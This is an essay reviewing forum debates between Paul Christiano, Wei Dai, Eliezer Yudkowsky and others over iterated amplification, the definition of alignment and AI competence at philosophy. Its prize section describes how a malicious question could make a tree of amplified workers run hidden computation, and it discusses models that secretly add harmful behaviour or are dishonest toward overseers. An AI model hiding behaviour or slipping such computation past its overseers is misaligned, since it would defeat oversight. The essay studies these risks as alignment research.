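Christiano thought that if AI turned out to be comparatively bad at philosophy, one of the most promising responses would be to make it better, and that factored cognition and debate were reasonable ways to try. But one reply in the earlier thread suggested that iterated amplification itself might make some kinds of progress easier than others. It works best on questions that people can split up, and philosophical questions may not split well. In that case, designers can't treat alignment and the balance of progress as separate problems.

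In mathematics, AI systems now prove hard theorems, often with a version of the proof that a computer can check line by line. Developers can use the checker to reward correct proofs during training, and people who can't follow a proof can still trust it. Philosophy has no such check. Bentham's Bulldog calls this the biggest part of the challenge in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought. Speakers on Forethought's podcast have discussed whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to judge work beyond one's own level.

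This supports Dai's view that success in one field needn't carry over to the other. Proof checkers exist because logicians worked out what makes a proof valid, and nobody has done the same for philosophical arguments. Dai had also argued that people understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does, so it would be suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for both. The gap may widen because there are stronger direct economic incentives to automate science than philosophy.

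AI could be good at philosophy even without a checker. Human philosophers don't have one either, and an AI could find objections and hidden assumptions faster than they do. Bentham's Bulldog is hopeful about this but doesn't claim it is guaranteed. Persuasion is more worrying, because a developer can measure whether an argument changed a listener's mind and train a model to do it more often, but has no similar way to measure whether the listener was right to change it.

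### Does the narrow definition hide the problem?

Dai objected that Christiano's definition moved crucial problems out of "alignment" and into "competence", which made them sound less important. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment organisation, had published a definition that covered everything needed for advanced AI to produce good outcomes. Dai argued that if a reader who knew that definition heard somebody express cautious optimism about Christiano's work, the reader would conclude that the whole problem was easier than the speaker meant.

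Christiano replied that MIRI had introduced the word "alignment" in a sense close to his own, and that almost all of its researchers worked on the narrower problem. But he agreed that a definition shouldn't settle priorities, and regretted writing that the excluded problems were "much less urgent". He still thought that motivation was the most urgent part. Eventually Dai said it would be best on the merits to call the broad problem "beneficial AI" and the narrow one "alignment", if everyone could coordinate on that, and Christiano said this would be great. This resolves most of the dispute over words, but people could still neglect the problems that the narrow term excludes.

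They also disagreed about how to describe the corruption of values. Christiano preferred to say that society's values will change and that people have preferences about how they change. Dai thought this assumed that there are no moral truths to discover. Mathematicians, for example, want their beliefs to be true, and don't merely have preferences about how those beliefs evolve. If people have true values and the future is optimised for the wrong ones, the loss could be enormous.

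Christiano asked for a case in which an AI would be good enough on one view of ethics but not on the other. Dai imagined a user who wants to find their true values by some method and asks the AI to help. If there are no moral truths, the AI can only check that the user really wants to use that method, but if there are, it could also predict that the method will fail and warn the user. Christiano replied that he had never meant "wants" so narrowly, and that an assistant who fails to mention something that would totally change your mind has made a mistake on either view.

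Dai had forgotten, or not noticed, that Christiano was using "want" in this idealised sense, and suggested that he add an adjective. The clarification removed much of the disagreement, but it also made some of the philosophy part of the narrow problem again, because somebody has to say what the idealised wants are. Christiano's original post had acknowledged that clarifying what the operator wants is part of alignment. An AI can try to help before that work is finished, while still unsure what its user would want on reflection, as a good human assistant does.

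Doubt about moral truth doesn't make it safe to leave the question to AI either. One commenter on LessWrong later argued that if there is no correct way to do philosophy, people have to decide which approaches they endorse before delegating to agents smarter than they are.

### Legible problems and the case for a pause

By 2025 Dai had a more general reason to worry about working on the narrower problem first. Dai's November post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy an AI until it is solved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems that leaders don't notice. Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems may do harm, and that the most important work is to make the other problems legible.

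Dai also suggested that Christiano might counter that less legible problems can depend on more legible ones. For example, researchers may have to learn how to align current models before they can align very capable ones. One way to align current models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Dai questioned how strong this dependence is, and would ask Christiano whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

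Dai's argument against working on visible problems depends on leaders holding back deployment while those problems remain unsolved. One commenter doubted that they would, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy anyway, solving the visible problems doesn't bring deployment forward by much, and Dai's argument is weaker.

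The same commenter asked why most philosophical problems couldn't wait until after people had built a corrigible AI. Dai answered with a link to an earlier comment about morality being unsolved. The commenter accepted that whoever can correct the AI might replace good answers with bad ones under public pressure. He or she proposed a worldwide search for philosophical talent, whose winners would work in an ivory tower. Another participant replied that this only moves the alignment problem to whatever institution controls the AI.

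In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, also from November 2025, Dai listed philosophical competence in AI as necessary both for AI-assisted safety research and for avoiding catastrophic philosophical errors later. Dai found it hard not to feel somewhat hopeless about explaining so many problems to the people who matter. Dai hoped that future AI advisers might understand the problems, but those advisers would need the philosophical competence that Dai considers neglected.

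Dai has since put more weight on pausing AI development. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai argues that some risks probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. One example is the risk to the welfare of AI systems, since protecting it may require understanding consciousness. Dai also criticises early AI safety researchers for paying too little attention to the possibility that alignment can't be solved in time without a pause.

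A pause would give people more time for philosophy, but Dai wrote on the EA Forum that a good outcome seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. One topic in Forethought's June 2026 interview with Dai, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, was whether people need to converge in this way or whether well-designed institutions could be enough. Christiano's approach fits better with institutions, since they could let people with different values keep deliberating without first agreeing on how to do it.

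## How the proposal was scrutinised

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety research at the funder Open Philanthropy, compared two research programmes in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*. MIRI hoped to produce a complete mathematical description of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. The alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea Dewey took largely from Christiano's writing. Dewey gave MIRI's programme about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping if researchers did little else, but lowered this to 10 per cent because the alternative looked better.

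In an EA Forum comment written by mid-September that year, Dai worried that Christiano's approach only looked better because fewer people had criticised it. Dai estimated that there had been at most a tenth as much online discussion of it as of MIRI's. Several people, including some at MIRI, had apparently looked into the approach without writing down their criticisms. Dai had been trying to point out difficulties, but Christiano seemed to be the only person who could argue the other side. Dai still considered the approach one of the most promising and wanted it to get more attention.

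Dewey's own post supports the complaint. Open Philanthropy had spent more than 100 hours trying to write out the case for MIRI's work and asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers. Dewey described the arguments for the alternative as "pretty loose".

Christiano replied that his approach was closer to concrete, which might more than make up for its having been discussed less. Someone else pointed out that he had also spent far fewer words than MIRI on justifying himself. Dai answered that this only meant there was little information either way. Another person had objections but expected the approach to be useful anyway. Dai asked whether these objections were written down anywhere, because each critic might think of a few problems, decide they weren't so bad, and never hear about the problems others had found.

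Dai also noticed that few people were judging the work. Christiano was one of four technical advisers on Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI, and all four had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Dai saw no sign that Open Philanthropy had consulted similarly sceptical advisers about its grant to OpenAI, where Christiano and another of the four worked. Someone replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its research better than Christiano, who had started out on MIRI's approach. Dai named eight other people Open Philanthropy could have asked.

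### A prize for criticism

In early 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. *Prize for probable problems* (2018) gave people until 20 April to post a link, and older work was eligible. Christiano would choose one to three favourites and didn't promise that his choices would be defensible. He most wanted criticism that raised a problem, considered the natural ways to fix it, and showed that they all failed.

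He also listed obstacles that might be fatal. Some parts of thinking might be both too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to split up safely. Corrigibility might be incoherent, too hard to learn, or lost during amplification. An overseer might be unable to tell what a model is doing even if amplification works well.

Half the prize money went to Dai for his post on corrigibility and the discussion around it. William, who also took part in that discussion, received $2,000 for explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic. Christiano classed this as a clarification, not a new observation. Since Dai's post had used "corrigibility" in a different sense from Christiano's, much of the prize money went to people for working out what the proposal was.

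The remaining $3,000 went to Eric Langlois, who criticised the mechanism itself. Langlois argued that even if each worker sees only small inputs, a tree of them can probably carry out any computation, as an ordinary computer can. A malicious question could then act as a program that the tree runs, even though no worker reads anything dangerous. Hackers already do something similar with ordinary software by chaining together fragments of a program's existing code to make it do what they want. Langlois also credited William Saunders with the point that workers who see less are less able to notice such an attack, so making each worker more secure may not make the whole system more secure.

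Another commenter argued that every level of the system must recognise questions unlike those it was trained on, and that a single failure anywhere could cause an accident. If each level has a 1 per cent chance of missing such a question, the chance of at least one miss over 100 levels is about 63 per cent. Christiano said this wasn't quite how amplification works, since it mostly breaks strange questions into familiar ones. But he agreed that the training needs a guarantee about questions nobody can sample yet. He hoped to get one by requiring only that the AI never make a special kind of really bad mistake, and said this "might well be the diciest part of the scheme".

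Participants also discussed at length whether amplification could match ordinary reinforcement learning on problems that need creative insight. Suppose a model has learned to search quickly for a string of bits that solves some puzzle, because it has noticed that the first bit is usually predictable. An overseer now needs a string one bit longer, and asks one copy to search the strings starting with 0 and another those starting with 1. The shortcut no longer helps, because the overseer has already fixed the first bit, and neither the overseer nor the copies can say what the shortcut was. One participant suggested first asking the model how likely each half is to contain a solution. This makes the search faster on average, but somebody objected that it only works for shortcuts of that form. The participant replied that a few general kinds of shortcut might be enough, but wasn't sure that this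 solved the problem entirely.

Christiano said what would count as failure. He wanted the extra cost of making an AI safe to shrink, as a proportion of the total, as AI became more complex. If safety always added one or ten times the cost of the AI itself, he would be pessimistic, and an extra cost that grew faster than the AI's own cost would mean doom. He also told one commenter that their earlier remark had "forced me to lower my overall goals" for security amplification, although he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

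### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote his objections on 16 March 2018 and published them that May, with Christiano's replies inserted, as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He complained that the proposal had too many free variables. Whenever he raised a problem, Christiano gave an answer that seemed to make some other problem worse, and Yudkowsky couldn't see any single version in which everything worked. He warned that he might be criticising his own misunderstanding.

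Yudkowsky's first objection was that good parts don't necessarily make a good whole. He imagined workers who each live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. Together they are supposed to invent an advanced method for training neural networks that requires calculus. He didn't see how they could, unless they were running a program that none of them understood. In that case their good intentions wouldn't matter, because nobody could tell whether the result was being used for good or evil. This is close to Dai's complaint about "human transistors".

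Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is safe because its parts are. He thought misalignment came from specific optimisation pressures, and hoped to combine safe agents without adding any. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a dangerous search together, and that this would put them "back to square one". He thought the disagreement was about how far people can split up intellectual work. He wanted to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, so they could run the experiment.

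Yudkowsky's second objection concerned imitation. Suppose someone trains an AI to write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. It is easy to check that the program solves them, but much harder to check that it doesn't also secretly send out phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, and Yudkowsky found that idea exciting. But he thought an AI capable of exact imitation would already be a dangerous superintelligence, while a rougher imitation could include harmful behaviour that people can't detect.

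Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, and said he wasn't relying on it. He planned to have a smarter overseer inspect each model's reasoning, and to use separate methods to prevent rare but catastrophic failures. If Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". His reply answers the complaint about free variables, but it makes the proposal depend on two other unsolved problems.

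They also discussed a scheme that compares the predictions of a million models to filter out dishonest ones. Yudkowsky objected that this would make the system a million times slower. Christiano said he had offered it only as an example of a possible solution, and had since become pessimistic about one way of reducing the computation it needs. He thought that even a system ten times slower would be almost totally doomed.

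Christiano called all of these difficulties legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them. But he thought MIRI's approach faced most of the same difficulties and was putting off the hardest ones. Yudkowsky concluded that the proposal couldn't produce a safe, powerful AI unless somebody already had one. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

### Learning the proposal from the public record

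Yudkowsky's warning about misunderstanding was reasonable. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, its earlier drafts contained serious errors that Christiano asked Zhu to correct, even though Zhu had discussed the agenda with him many times. In the published version, Zhu was still confused about the sense in which HCH would approve of the trained model's thinking.

The FAQ also corrects the assumption, which people often made, that Christiano's optimism about his agenda meant he believed he had solved alignment. He considered the agenda far from complete. The open problems included guaranteeing good behaviour in the worst case, interpreting a neural network's internal reasoning, defining corrigibility precisely, and amplifying an AI without making it unsafe. One reader said the FAQ was the first thing that made the whole agenda understandable, and a major reason they later went to work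 on it.

Yudkowsky didn't want to argue at length about the FAQ until he knew whether Christiano agreed with it. Christiano then argued that there was more than a one in three chance that alignment methods would keep working as AI grew, without much extra work each time. He thought Yudkowsky was more than 90 per cent confident of the opposite. One onlooker found it hard to tell whether they were making progress, since most of the exchange consisted of Christiano rejecting Yudkowsky's interpretations. The onlooker asked why they didn't spend a weekend together and sort it out. Another reader replied that a private conversation might be more efficient, but that nobody else would learn from it.

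Two years later, the proposal was not much clearer. Nguyen's 2020 overview includes Christiano's corrections word for word, but Christiano had read only the first third to half of it. For example, Nguyen had written that iterated amplification was meant to prevent catastrophic mistakes, and Christiano answered that it was meant to prevent only catastrophes the AI causes on purpose.

Rice still did not understand how corrigibility differs from intent alignment, and asked in a comment under the overview for an example of an AI that is corrigible but not intent aligned. Rice had read Christiano as saying that neither implies the other. In 2018, though, Christiano's intuition had been that corrigibility does imply alignment, so a reader of his comments could find both answers.

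One reply described a user who wants an AI to act on its own best guesses and refuse correction, so that other people can predict what it will do. If the AI knows this, it can't both accept correction and do what its user wants. Another reply gave the example of a character in a novel who creates a separate part of their mind to pursue a goal. It gets the goal slightly wrong but lets the character delete that part. Someone answered that the part still seemed intent aligned, because it was trying to do the right thing. Rice had compiled the index and still needed to ask, so a newcomer had little chance of working it out from the index alone.

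### Did the comment threads work as peer review?

In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), Dai argues for writing comments because it feels more like play than work, exposes gaps in one's knowledge, and produces new ideas by bringing different lines of research together. Dai's examples of such ideas are the "human safety problem" and the comparison between philosophy and a powerful kind of computation, both of which are central to Dai's case that philosophy can't wait. The post is about how individuals can do better research, and Dai distinguishes this from the claim that forums are a good way for a field to communicate. But it follows an earlier post with a stronger claim as its title, *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review*.

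The exchanges with Christiano give that claim some support. A journal referee usually sees a finished paper and sends comments through an editor. Dai could ask Christiano what he meant by a word, learn that his objection didn't apply, and make a better one the same week. Christiano also did things that few authors do for a referee: he paid people to attack his proposal, published his disagreements with Yudkowsky alongside Yudkowsky's own words, and lowered his goals because of a comment.

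This scrutiny depended on a few people with time to spare. Dai knew of no organisation that explicitly supported researchers in spending much of their time commenting. Dai and William both appear in the corrigibility thread and were two of the three prizewinners. Christiano had to answer nearly everything himself, and one participant in the prize thread hoped that enough people would eventually understand the ideas to make progress without him. Rice's index was useful because the discussion was spread over Christiano's blog, LessWrong and the EA Forum.

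Christiano saw some of these dangers himself. In *AMA* (2021), a question-and-answer session on LessWrong, someone asked him to imagine that his research had turned out to be harmful and explain why. He said the most plausible reason was that he had crowded out people who would have done better work. They might feel that they had to engage with his ideas to be taken seriously, or his influence might have left the field looking like "a confused mess with sloppy standards". He also said there was a big gap between what he had written up and what he would like to.

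The threads clarified what Christiano meant and exposed weak steps in his argument, but they were much less useful for determining whether the proposal would work. Many of the disagreements depended on whether people can break up difficult questions without losing what matters, and more discussion couldn't settle that. Christiano wanted experiments, and Dai wanted to see the method applied to a real sentence. The prize didn't require either, so the entries were mostly arguments.

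### What became of iterated amplification

By 2021 Christiano had left OpenAI, largely to do more theoretical work. When *AMA* participants asked which work he was most proud of, he gave two candidates. One was making reinforcement learning from human feedback more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it. The other was a line of theory that began with AIs trained to take actions their overseer approves of, continued through iterated amplification, and ended with "getting a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification" and starting his next project.

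He didn't explain there what the limits were, so it is hard to say how much his critics influenced him. He described iterated amplification as a step toward something else, though he did not call the work a failure. His new plan was to look for an algorithm that laboratories could adopt immediately. He thought there was about an even chance of finding one that looks on paper as if it should work for powerful AI, and believed most people around him were less hopeful.

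On the podcast AXRP in December 2021, Christiano still used "alignment" to mean intent alignment, the narrow sense that he and Dai had argued about in 2018.

Christiano's other candidate, training models on people's ratings, was more successful in practice. In March 2024, Dai said that AI laboratories were still not deploying methods like iterated amplification.
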